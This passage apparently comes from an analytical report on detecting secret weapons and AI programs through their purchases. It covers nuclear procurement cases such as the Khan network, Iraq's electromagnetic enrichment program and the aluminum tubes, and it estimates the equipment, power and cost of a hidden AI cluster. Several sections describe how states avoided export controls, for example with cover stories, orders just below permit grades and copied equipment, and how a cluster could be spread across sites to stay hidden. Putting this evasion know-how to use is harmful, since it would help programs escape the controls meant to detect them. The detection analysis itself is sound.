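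Even with such good intelligence, the Americans and their partners missed many centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also aboard the *BBC China* when they searched it. They learned of these parts only when the shipment reached Libya and the Libyans handed them over.

The parts and papers in Libya were most useful for tracing other suppliers. Tahir told Malaysian police about the network's connections in several countries but left out South Africa. American investigators found Tradefin anyway, because the lathe had ended up in Libya along with import and export records. The Americans asked South Africa to investigate in December 2003, but the police there could at first find only the record of one lathe that had come from Dubai and gone back. Nine months later, they raided the factory and found the piping system, which still had no shipping address.

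### The pump maker's inquiries

Pakistan still needed spare parts after Khan's arrest. In 2006, a large European manufacturer of vacuum equipment recognized an attempt to buy them before any goods shipped. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) reconstructs what happened without naming the manufacturer or the two trading firms.

On October 14 a trading company sent the same request for pumps and repair kits to sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The manufacturer suspected the company of buying for Pakistan's nuclear program. Five days later the company sent the request to another European agent. It had also asked the German office for a different set of pumps. On October 16 a second trading company, in Dubai, sent an identical request for those pumps to the offices in Germany and Singapore. About two weeks later the first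 company sent that request to the German office again.

The sales agent in Singapore saw a single inquiry from a company in Dubai, which could easily have been innocent. Only staff at headquarters could see the pattern, because a central export control office there collected suspicious inquiries from all the sales offices. The export control office told the sales offices not to supply the goods and notified the authorities.

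The office looked at who was asking, whether they named an end user, and how often the same list turned up elsewhere. The goods alone would not have exposed the buyers, since the items in such inquiries often need no license. This sorting is necessary because illicit requests make up less than 0.1 percent of the inquiries the manufacturer receives. Out of 100,000 inquiries, fewer than 100 would be illicit. Wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest ones would produce about 1,000 false alarms, at least ten for every real case.

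Detection took weeks instead of years, but this was easier than finding a new program because the manufacturer already knew that Pakistan had a centrifuge plant and already suspected the first company. Its refusal also kept only its own products from the two trading companies. Both were still looking for similar goods in 2007 and 2008, and they may have bought some from another supplier.

### The steel for Iran

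The American case against Parviz Khaki, the Iranian buyer who allegedly wanted 20 tons of maraging steel, depended on an undercover agent. Prosecutors allege that Khaki first asked a contact in China for the steel in December 2008 and then discussed it with Zongcheng Yi, a Guangzhou businessman in touch with an American supplier. In March 2009 Khaki began corresponding with a federal agent posing as a smuggler. The agent said that the supplier could not legally sell Khaki the steel, but that he himself might get it out of the country for a fee.

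The government had therefore found out about the inquiry within about three months. Prosecutors did not explain how, so it is unclear from the case whether the supplier reported it. Police in the Philippines arrested Khaki in May 2012, more than three years after he first wrote to the agent. Yi was still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges in a statement that Iran Watch reproduces.

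Other goods reached Iran in the meantime. Yi allegedly bought two lathes from an American company and sent them through Hong Kong in June 2009, three months after the undercover agent made contact. Nickel alloy followed the same route after one of the conspirators named a Chinese company as the buyer. Lathes and nickel alloy have many ordinary customers, unlike the rotor-grade steel that Khaki was discussing with the agent.

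### How governments and the IAEA combine reports

The pump manufacturer could compare only the inquiries it received. If the two trading companies had written to different manufacturers, neither manufacturer would have seen the repetition. A national export control office could have seen it if both manufacturers were in its country and reported their inquiries. If the manufacturers were in different countries, someone would have to combine the national reports.

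The IAEA could do this, but governments must tell it about only some of the trade. Its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access, requires states to report exports of equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Albright and Hinderstein argue that this catches the wrong transactions. A smuggler who exports a centrifuge part calls it something else, so the exporting government doesn't know there is anything to report. The smuggler is more likely to get a license for a dual-use machine tool by lying about its purpose, and that license at least records the machine and the buyer. They therefore want states to report dual-use exports as well.

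They also found that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told one another about the exports they refused but not the ones they approved, and that the IAEA did not routinely receive information about either. This was a gap because an analyst estimating what a country can build needs to know what it obtained as well as what it was refused.

Governments can fill some of these gaps voluntarily. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a scheme in which states send the IAEA extra trade data, including shipping routes, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. After the Khan network came to light, the IAEA also set up a unit to analyze nuclear trade. Companies can pass suspicious inquiries to it through their governments.

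Analysts compare this information with what inspectors find and with public sources. Twice a day, the agency's software searches for news, company announcements, scientific articles and other material, labels each item by country and facility, and ranks it by likely relevance. An analyst then checks the results. A purchase of high-vacuum pumps might mean little alone but would matter more if the buyer's address matched an undeclared site, or if the buyer's engineers had published work on rotors. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI that could include shipping data on computing hardware. She rates it as feasible in the short term because researchers could build it without any government's consent.

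### Searching public trade records

In *Signals in the Noise*, Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021) tested whether public trade data could reveal new front companies without secret intelligence or company files. Their two-year pilot brought together the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear dangers, and C4ADS, a nonprofit that uses data to investigate illicit networks.

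Investigators used bills of lading, shipping documents that name the sender and receiver of a cargo. National trade statistics leave out those names, so they can show that a country's pump imports have doubled but not who bought the pumps.

Searching for goods on export control lists worked badly because customs codes are too broad. A single code may cover a few sensitive pumps and thousands of ordinary ones, so a search brings up too many honest buyers. The team therefore started with companies in one country that governments or researchers had already linked to illicit nuclear purchases. They identified those companies' foreign suppliers, then looked for other companies in the same country that bought from them. A new company that shared several specialized suppliers with one of the original companies deserved a closer look.

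Machine learning helped clean the records and rank the results. Automated preparation saved hundreds of hours and helped the analysts identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies as earlier manual work had. In a baseline study of more than four million records, the software produced 50 new leads. The team identified at least ten companies that the US government then added to an export control list during the project.

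Those ten listings are good evidence that the method can find companies that matter to a government. They don't show how many leads were false or how many smugglers the search missed. The method also needs a known smuggler to start from, so a new program that used new front companies and new suppliers could escape it. It works best for specialized goods with few suppliers and few customers. A maker of rotor-balancing machines has a short customer list, so one suspicious customer is some reason to suspect the others. Nvidia has so many customers that sharing it as a supplier with a chip smuggler would be very weak evidence against a company.

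## When did nuclear purchases mislead analysts or reveal nothing?

Searching trade records works only if analysts know which goods or buyers to look for. In the 1980s Iraq built a huge enrichment program largely from goods that no government was watching. In 2001 American intelligence noticed a suspicious Iraqi purchase, but the CIA misread it.

### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Iraq's main enrichment program used electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) rather than centrifuges. In EMIS, a strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions, and uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve than the heavier uranium-238. After a half-circle with a radius of one meter, the two isotopes are about 13 millimeters apart, so separate pockets can collect them. The United States had used EMIS for its first uranium bomb, but most experts thought it too inefficient for anyone to try again.

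Iraq chose EMIS in 1981, partly because the science was mostly public and the main equipment was on no nuclear export control list, according to Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks' *EMIS Procurement*. Iraqi officials also considered gaseous diffusion, but they told UN inspectors that they had rejected it partly because the purchases might attract attention, as Davis and Kay report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Fear of detection therefore helped push Iraq toward a method that nobody was looking for.

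| Goods | What Iraq bought abroad | Why suppliers raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Soft iron for magnets | Over 5,600 tonnes from six European companies | Iraq ordered rough pieces and finished them at home |
| Hollow copper conductor | About 800 tonnes from a Finnish company | The copper was very specialized, but the company apparently never questioned its use |
| High-voltage power supplies | About 40 from seven companies | Iraq placed small orders with cover stories, then copied some of the units |
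| Graphite | Supplies from France and Britain | Iraq accepted a grade just below the one that needed a permit |
| Buildings at Tarmiya, the main site | A contract worth over $100 million with a Yugoslav state company | Iraq said the site would make heavy military equipment |

One European foundry could have noticed a connection between two orders. An Iraqi state company ordered six large iron pieces, and at about the same time another European company ordered 28, six of them identical to the Iraqi ones. Repeated orders like these later exposed Pakistan's pump buyers, but the foundry had no reason to associate rough iron with uranium. Universal Voltronics, an American company, had more evidence when it sold Iraq six power supplies. Iraq's end-user statement said they were for radio-frequency heating and electrical testing, which fitted their general specifications, but five of the six had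 the voltage stability that electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) requires.

Iron and copper in such quantities suggest enormous magnets, but different companies supplied the two metals. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections, leave open whether intelligence agencies should have noticed the amounts. Even a complete list of purchases might not have exposed the program, because experts had dismissed EMIS. Some found it hard to believe that Iraq had relied on it even after inspectors began to uncover the evidence.

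During the 1991 Gulf War, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Inspectors who visited after the war ruled out both. A defector then described a huge EMIS project, and observers saw trucks moving large disks that could be magnet parts. On June 28, inspectors climbed a water tower at a military compound, saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back, and drove around the site to photograph them. Iraq admitted to the program only after this. Eight of the planned 70 separators were running at Tarmiya when the war began. According to Davis and Kay, the full plant could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year.

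### Iraq's aluminum tubes

After this failure, analysts had good reason to take odd Iraqi purchases seriously. In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, and helped stop a shipment in Jordan. The tubes were made of 7075 alloy and were 900 millimeters long and 81 millimeters in diameter, with walls 3.3 millimeters thick. UN rules barred Iraq from importing them because tubes of that strength and width can be used as centrifuge rotors.

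The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. Its analysts pointed to the alloy and the width, which was close to that of a 1950s centrifuge rotor. The tolerances seemed too fine for a simple rocket, and Iraq was paying a high price and buying through intermediaries. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies accepted the centrifuge explanation. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the UN Security Council the following February as part of the case against Iraq.

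Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. Iraq already made an 81-millimeter artillery rocket from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. The tubes' walls were about three times as thick as those of the 1950s rotor. Thicker walls add weight that the bearing and motor must handle, though they don't make a spinning tube burst at a lower speed. Aluminum would also have been a step backward, since Iraq had worked on maraging-steel and carbon-fiber rotors before 1991.

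An engineer could probably have cut and thinned the tubes to make some kind of rotor, so the specialists could not rule out centrifuge use. But a rocket factory could use the tubes as they were. The fine tolerances were the best remaining evidence for centrifuges, but Iraqi engineers said they had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate without redesigning them.

On March 7, 2003, the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of any purpose except rockets. The Institute for Science and International Security's *All Reports* lists a March 10 paper by its founder, David Albright, that also questioned the CIA's assessment. The American-led invasion began on March 20.

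In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It found no effort to restart enrichment after 1991. The group also looked into two Iraqi contracts for magnet production lines. One line could have made samarium-cobalt magnets, a type Iraq had used in its old nuclear program, but neither line arrived.

### North Korea's purchases

Analysts correctly took North Korea's purchases as a sign of uranium enrichment but could not work out the program's size or location. In 2002 US intelligence learned that North Korea was buying enough aluminum tubes for thousands of centrifuges, according to Arms Control Wonk (2014). This made the program look much bigger than the research effort officials already suspected. The Belfer Center's *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* lists about two dozen sample centrifuges and 150 tons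 of high-strength tubes from a Russian trader. It also quotes a 2007 report in which US intelligence expressed high confidence that North Korea had sought to enrich uranium but said that its progress was unknown.

Albright thought the government had again inferred too much from tubes. In Albright (2007), *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, he questioned the claim that North Korea had or was building a large plant. By October 2010, he and his colleague Paul Brannan had concluded that North Korea could build a pilot plant. Albright estimated from its foreign purchases that it might have 500 to 1,000 centrifuges, according to Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2010). UPI (2010) reported that he and Brannan had found no evidence that North Korea had bought the material for a 3,000-centrifuge plant. Albright also quoted a Western intelligence official who said the centrifuges could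 be at any of thousands of sites.

Five weeks later, North Korean officials showed three visitors from Stanford a hall with 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, the country's best-known nuclear site. One visitor, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, had expected a "couple of dozen," according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. He had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was part of the fuel factory. He wrote in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) that the plant had gone undetected and well exceeded his own estimate and those of most other analysts.

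The plant's chief process engineer gave its capacity as 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 per machine, close to the figure for a Pakistani P-2. The machines could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged them. The engineer said that North Korea had made every component itself, but he gave no concrete answer about bearings or the machines for shaping rotors. Hecker noted that outsiders knew little about what the country could manufacture.

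His hosts said they had started work on the plant in April 2009, only 19 months earlier. They had probably learned to build and run centrifuges somewhere else first. Heinonen (2020), in *Annex*, placed this earlier research at a site that was still unknown ten years after the visit. The large tube purchases came about seven years before construction began, so looking for a burst of new orders in 2009 might have revealed little.

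### Magnets for Iran

The dispute over Iran's ring magnets began in February 2013, when Albright's institute publicized the late-2011 inquiry for 100,000 of them. The institute concluded that the magnets were "ready for use in IR-1 centrifuges," Iran's version of the P-1. Iran was already running thousands of centrifuges, so the question was whether it planned to build many more. At two magnets per machine, 100,000 would be enough for 50,000 centrifuges, more than five times as many as Iran had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013).

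The institute had consulted a centrifuge expert and an unnamed European government. In 2012, Canada had also sanctioned the trading company behind the inquiry for supporting sensitive Iranian activities, but Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis pointed out that Canada had never publicly said what the company did.

Yousaf Butt, a nuclear physicist, thought that the institute and The Washington Post, which first reported the story, had greatly exaggerated the importance of the inquiry. In LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, he accepted that such common magnets could work in the bearings of an IR-1 but called the evidence very thin.

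Common Dreams (2013) quotes his other objections. The institute had said the magnets' dimensions were "almost exactly" right, but ceramic magnets are brittle and hard to machine, so a centrifuge builder would normally order the exact size. The buyer also introduced itself as "a great factory in south of Iran," which was surprisingly open for a secret program. The apparent supplier was a tiny firm in Chennai, India, that sold magnets for loudspeakers and refrigerators.

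The objection about size is stronger than the one about openness, because a front company can write openly to suppliers, as Pakistan's pump buyers did. An ordinary magnetic material doesn't rule out a centrifuge either. Before 1991 Iraq had bought 240,000 ferrite magnet spacers for centrifuge motors, according to Davis and Kay. Outsiders could not check the exact size because the institute had withheld it to avoid helping other centrifuge builders.

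Even a perfect match would have shown only that someone was interested in buying. Patrick Pexton, the Post's ombudsman, reviewed the story after Butt complained. In an email that *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (Butt 2014) reproduces, Pexton questioned the Post's use of the word "order" and noted that the Post had no evidence of a completed purchase. A company that asks for 100,000 magnets may be checking the price, or it may send the same request to ten suppliers. An analyst who counted each of those requests as a separate order would arrive at a million magnets.

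Butt also accuses Albright's institute of persistent exaggeration. He cites a 2002 article in which the institute wrongly suggested that Iraq might have rebuilt a secret uranium extraction plant. But Albright also doubted the centrifuge explanation for Iraq's tubes and underestimated the number of centrifuges in North Korea. His mistakes went in both directions, so a general rule to be more or less suspicious would not have corrected them.

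### Could a patient state do without foreign suppliers?

R. Scott Kemp argues that nearly any state can build a simple centrifuge from uncontrolled materials. If he is right, analysts may find few revealing purchases. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He concluded that the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing became good enough to make centrifuges.

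Part of Kemp's evidence comes from an American experiment around 1960. The US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to know how easily other countries could build the simple centrifuge that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped to develop in the Soviet Union, so it paid Union Carbide to try. By Kemp's account, quoted by the National Security Archive, a team of no more than 15 people mastered the machine within 15 months. A state could make up for the machine's low output by running its plant for longer.

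Kemp thinks the remaining barrier is the ability to run a research program. He says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions. He therefore wants governments to focus on why states seek nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he called it "misguided" to believe that most countries need imports to build a bomb.

The historical record seems to contradict him. Bunn, Malin and Potter write in *Preventing Black Market Trade in Nuclear Technology* that every nuclear weapons program for decades has relied extensively on illicit imports. They argue that blocking purchases has sometimes slowed programs and raised their costs, giving diplomacy more time. Albright and Stricker argue in *Flawed Bloomberg Article on Iran Nuclear Sanctions* that sanctions forced Iran to make poor substitutes that were unsuitable for centrifuges.

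A state may buy abroad for convenience, even when it could manage without imports. Iraqi engineers said they could have made the vacuum pumps for electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) themselves, but they bought them because they could get enough without arousing suspicion. Iraq also tried to make graphite, with poor results, and gave up because imports were easy. Soft iron was more difficult to make, and Iraq needed a foreign-built foundry before it could produce large pieces of the right quality in 1990.

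Iraq's power supplies are the best test of how a state buys equipment when it fears exposure. Its main plant needed almost 1,500, and Iraq worried that buying so many from a few makers would alert foreign governments. It bought about 40 and copied some of them, but it still had to import most of the parts inside, which were cheap and easy to find. This supports Kemp's view that a state can avoid the most revealing purchases, although Iraq still depended on foreign suppliers. A state that makes its own accelerators could also depend on them.

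### Simulating concealment and detection

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, simulate a race between technologies that help states build weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. They include AI because it might replace some of the scarce experts that a weapons program needs. The model gives each side a score, starting at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. Concealment improves along a smooth curve toward a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps. The probability of detecting an attempt is

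p = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4g))

where g is the concealment score minus the detection score. The model assumes that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years on average. It then adds up the attempts likely to escape detection over a decade. The table gives the chance of at least one.

| Assumed AI progress | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early detection upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, with more attempts as hiding gets easier |
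|---|---|---|---|
| Limited: concealment doubles about every 3 years at first | 16% | Under 1% | 16% |
| Disruptive: about every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% |
| Transformative: about every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions, and Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem rather than a forecast. Small differences between the scores have a large effect. The formula gives a 98 percent chance of detecting an attempt when detection is 10 points ahead, but 12 percent when concealment is 10 points ahead. The results therefore depend mostly on when concealment overtakes detection, and no one has measured either score. The model also combines purchases, satellites and intelligence into a single detection score, so it cannot show how much purchases contribute.

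The main historical check is a count of four secret programs discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began earlier, leaves two discoveries in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. That is close to the model's assumed rate of 0.05, but the count omits any program that nobody found. If governments detected 90 percent of attempts, 0.06 discoveries a year would mean about 0.07 attempts. If they detected half, it would mean 0.12, more than double the model's rate. The 90 percent figure that Allison and Herzog use comes from an IAEA standard for detecting diverted nuclear material, so it doesn't show what share of secret programs governments have found.

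The same bias affects the argument that weapons programs always buy abroad, because a program that bought little would be harder to find and so less likely to appear in the record. Programs that came to light for reasons other than purchases are therefore especially useful for testing the argument. War, inspections and a defector exposed Iraq's EMIS program, which had imported thousands of tonnes of material. North Korea showed its plant to visitors after years of foreign purchases, although outsiders don't know how many of those goods ended up in it. Both cases suggest that heavy buying is not just a result of how governments find programs, but the purchases did not lead anyone to the plant in either case.

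False alarms are also missing from the record, because officials who investigate a strange order and find an innocent buyer rarely publish the result. The Iraqi tubes became famous because they helped to justify a war, so that case can't show how often suspicious purchases turn out to be harmless.

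## What would a hidden AI cluster have to buy?

Inspectors worked out what Iraq and Libya had bought partly from the equipment they found in those countries. For a hidden AI cluster, the best substitute is the equipment lists that manufacturers publish for open clusters, because a secret one would probably use the same machines. The estimates below are for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody tried to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites between those two sizes.

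### How many racks

Server makers now sell many of Nvidia's newest accelerators in complete racks, and can bill a whole rack on a single invoice. One of these racks, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs. *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026), a datasheet from the server maker Supermicro, also lists 36 ordinary processors, nine trays of switches that link the GPUs, and eight shelves of power supplies.

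To convert GPUs into H100e, the research group Epoch AI compares their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the number format it believes most large training runs use. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

where the last figure is the speed of one H100. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of a data center in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, counts 110,000 Blackwell GPUs as 278,000 H100e, or about 2.53 each. A rack of 72 therefore provides about 182 H100e, so the smaller cluster needs 55 racks and the larger one 550.

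In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had shipped the next generation, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia lists each Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, as fast as 8.8 H100s. The choice of hardware changes the shopping list for 100,000 H100e a great deal:

| | H100 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100,000 | 39,600 | 11,300 |
| Units to deliver | 12,500 eight-GPU servers | 550 racks | 157 racks |
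| Power | 120 MW | 85 MW before cooling | 28 MW |

The figures in the Vera Rubin column depend on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU is only about four times as fast as an H100, so matching 100,000 H100s would take 344 racks and about 62 MW.

A state under export controls may not be able to get the newest racks. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that standalone GPUs such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle. A program that relied on them would have to buy nearly nine times as many GPUs and find over four times as much power as one with access to Vera Rubin.

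An analyst counting chips can misread even a genuine invoice. Nvidia uses the name GB200 for a module containing two GPUs, but Epoch AI warns that people in the industry usually mean single GPUs when they count "GB200" chips. This mistake would double or halve the estimated size of the cluster.

### How much power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power needed for 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, so 100,000 would need about 120 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, which would put 100,000 H100e at 100 MW.

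Colossus 2 is a real example for Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW of IT power (the power available to servers and network equipment), or 85 MW per 100,000 H100e. The Supermicro datasheet supports this figure. It lists 132 to 140 kW for a GB300 rack, so the 550 racks needed for 100,000 H100e would draw 73 to 77 MW. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, which makes the total 83 to 88 MW.

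The site also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. On these assumptions, the larger cluster would need 102 to 119 MW and the smaller one 10 to 12 MW.

These ratios go out of date quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt had grown 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips. An analyst who discovered a 100 MW power connection could infer about 83,000 H100e if the site held H100s, but about 350,000 if it held Vera Rubin racks.

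### The bill of materials

The table uses GB300 racks because manufacturers have published detailed plans for clusters of them. It includes no spares.

| Item | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,960 | 39,600 | 72 per rack |
| Racks | 55 | 550 | 182 H100e per rack |
| Switches between racks | 280–450 | About 4,500 | Published designs, scaled by number of GPUs |
| Optical transceivers | About 16,000 | About 238,000 | Four per GPU in the smaller network, six in the larger |
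| Coolant distribution units (CDUs) | 7 | 69 | One for every eight racks |
| Chillers | 6 | 52 | 1.65 MW each, as at Colossus 2 |
| Transformers, each with switchgear | 5 | 48 | Assumes 2.5 MW each |
| Backup generators | 4 | 40 | Assumes 3 MW each |

The network grows faster than the rest of the cluster. GPUs in different racks exchange data over optical fiber, and a transceiver at each end of a link converts electrical signals into light and back. Cisco, which makes network equipment, lists 328 switches and 18,432 transceivers for the network that joins the GPUs in 64 racks. For 512 racks, it lists 4,160 switches and 221,184 transceivers. Eight times as many racks need twelve times as many transceivers because the larger network has a third layer of switches. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* describes a design with three layers even for 4,608 GPUs of the previous GB200 model, which raises the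 number of switches to 520. The range for the smaller cluster comes from these two designs.

Liquid carries most of the heat out of a GB300 rack. Lenovo's figures for its version are 118 kW cooled by liquid and 18 kW by air. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the liquid through the racks and passes the heat to the building's cooling system, where chillers or large outdoor fans get rid of it. The number of chillers in the table is based on a satellite image of Colossus 2 that showed 121 chillers, which Epoch AI judged could support about 200 MW.

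The transformer and generator sizes are assumptions, and there are enough units to carry the whole site's highest estimated load. The larger cluster would also need either a grid substation or its own power plant.

A hidden program might manage without some of this equipment. Engineers save copies of a model during training and can resume from them after a power cut, so generators are useful but not essential. Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at 45°C, so in most climates outdoor fans can cool it without refrigeration. The program would avoid the most purchases by using a data center that the state already has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, many of them large enough for the smaller cluster. The building might lack pipes for liquid cooling, but Supermicro sells a unit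 that stands beside a rack and transfers the rack's heat to the room's air.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory is missing from the table because the cluster's buyer never orders it separately. Koopmanschap and Barten name three makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant, usually one belonging to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, builds their memory into the accelerator before the finished chip goes on sale. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, so a cluster of Rubin GPUs totaling 100,000 H100e would hold about 3.3 petabytes.

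Only a state that makes its own accelerators has to find a supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because finished accelerators already contain it. A memory maker's sales records would show the chip company's order, not who later bought the chips. Libya similarly did not have to look for bearings or magnets for the centrifuges it bought assembled.

### Cost

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley estimates of about $4 million for a GB300 rack and $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack. An industry source gave Tom's Hardware figures of $6 million to $6.5 million for the GB300 and $5 million to $7 million for Vera Rubin. At these prices, the 550 GB300 racks would cost $2.2 billion to $3.6 billion, and the 157 Vera Rubin racks $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. The newer hardware is therefore cheaper for the same computing power,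 despite its higher price per rack.

For a complete site, Epoch AI allows $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility connections for the other $12 billion. At 85 MW, the larger cluster comes to

0.085 × ($26 billion + $12 billion) = $2.2 billion + $1.0 billion = $3.2 billion

and the smaller one to about $320 million. The first part agrees with the lower rack price.

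Building in a cheaper country saves only a little. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that constructing a 400 MW data center costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. Cutting construction costs by the same 40 percent would take about $400 million, or an eighth, off the total cost of the larger cluster.

### Delivery times

Nvidia could supply the accelerators quickly if it chose to. Its data center business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, or nearly $1.2 billion a day. At $4 million each, 550 GB300 racks are worth about two days of those sales. Vera Rubin is newer and scarcer. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter. The 157 racks would be about 6 percent of that, or less than six days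 of Vera Rubin sales. A buyer's actual wait depends on its place in the queue.

Building the site takes longer. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and Epoch AI believes the first 110,000 GPUs were running by October 19, less than eight months later. xAI had built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). Both projects were unusually fast, and xAI had no need to hide its orders. To get power quickly at Colossus 2, it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi.

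Other builders may face much longer waits. Brookings says that a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States and that key components can become bottlenecks. The first large orders for a new site will therefore probably be for power equipment. Those orders could give an analyst more warning than accelerator purchases, since Epoch AI assumes that accelerators go into use about three months after they are sold.

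### The cluster beside a centrifuge plant

The centrifuge plant in this table is the one-bomb-a-year plant with 1,000 P-2 machines. The AI columns again assume GB300 racks.

| | Centrifuge plant | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 MW | 10–12 MW | 102–119 MW |
| Floor area | 500–1,000 m² | About 2,000 m² | About 20,000 m² |
| Money | Perhaps $20 million | About $320 million | About $3.2 billion |
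| Specialized parts | About 100,000, of 100 kinds | About 20,000, of three main kinds | About 280,000, of the same kinds |
| Possible suppliers | A few firms for some items, dozens for others | Very few accelerator designers, several rack makers, dozens of power and cooling firms | The same |

Some of these figures are rough. Kemp's $20 million estimate dates from 2014 and may be too low for a plant that has to buy through smugglers. The floor area for 10,000 H100e comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the larger figure is ten times that. The 550 racks would occupy only about 350 square meters, with aisles, cooling and electrical equipment taking up most of the remaining space. The part counts for the AI clusters cover GPUs, switches and transceivers as the buyer receives them, while the centrifuge count includes every component in every machine.

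The whole centrifuge plant uses less power than two GB300 racks. The larger cluster costs about 160 times as much as the plant and needs at least 500 times as much power.

A centrifuge plant requires more parts than an AI cluster, but a state with good workshops can make many of them itself. It then has to import only a short list of items, such as rotor metal, a flow-forming machine and a balancing machine. These cost little compared with a cluster, and few other customers have a reason to order them together.

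A hidden cluster would have to buy much the same things as any other AI data center. Epoch AI tracks 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power, which it estimates hold a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity. The larger hidden cluster would add less than 0.6 percent to their power. The smaller one would be even harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers are larger than 10 MW, and that 10,000 to 30,000 are larger than 0.1 MW. Most of them also buy transformers, generators and cooling equipment. A government would find it hard to keep a $3 billion project out of its budget, but suppliers could see the project as a fairly ordinary customer.

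The comparison also depends on the threshold chosen for AI. The amount of uranium in a bomb sets a natural minimum for a weapons plant, but 10,000 and 100,000 H100e are just round numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. A hidden program aiming for a fixed level of ability can therefore buy fewer chips if it waits, but one trying to keep up with the leading companies has to keep buying.

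The same work describes dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers that train one model together. Each site would need only about 6 MW, which makes the buildings much easier to hide. The state would still have to buy all 100,000 chips, and probably some extra to make up for the slower links between sites.

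## Can accelerators be traced to a hidden buyer?

A state that spreads its cluster over 20 buildings still has to obtain every accelerator, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing power, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Outside China, TSMC makes nearly all of these chips. It also does most of the advanced packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no other packager of comparable scale or yield.

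Finished accelerators are also easy to count because each has a serial number, and data-center models have almost no use outside data centers. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) gave similar reasons for governing AI through computing power instead of data or algorithms, which people can copy.

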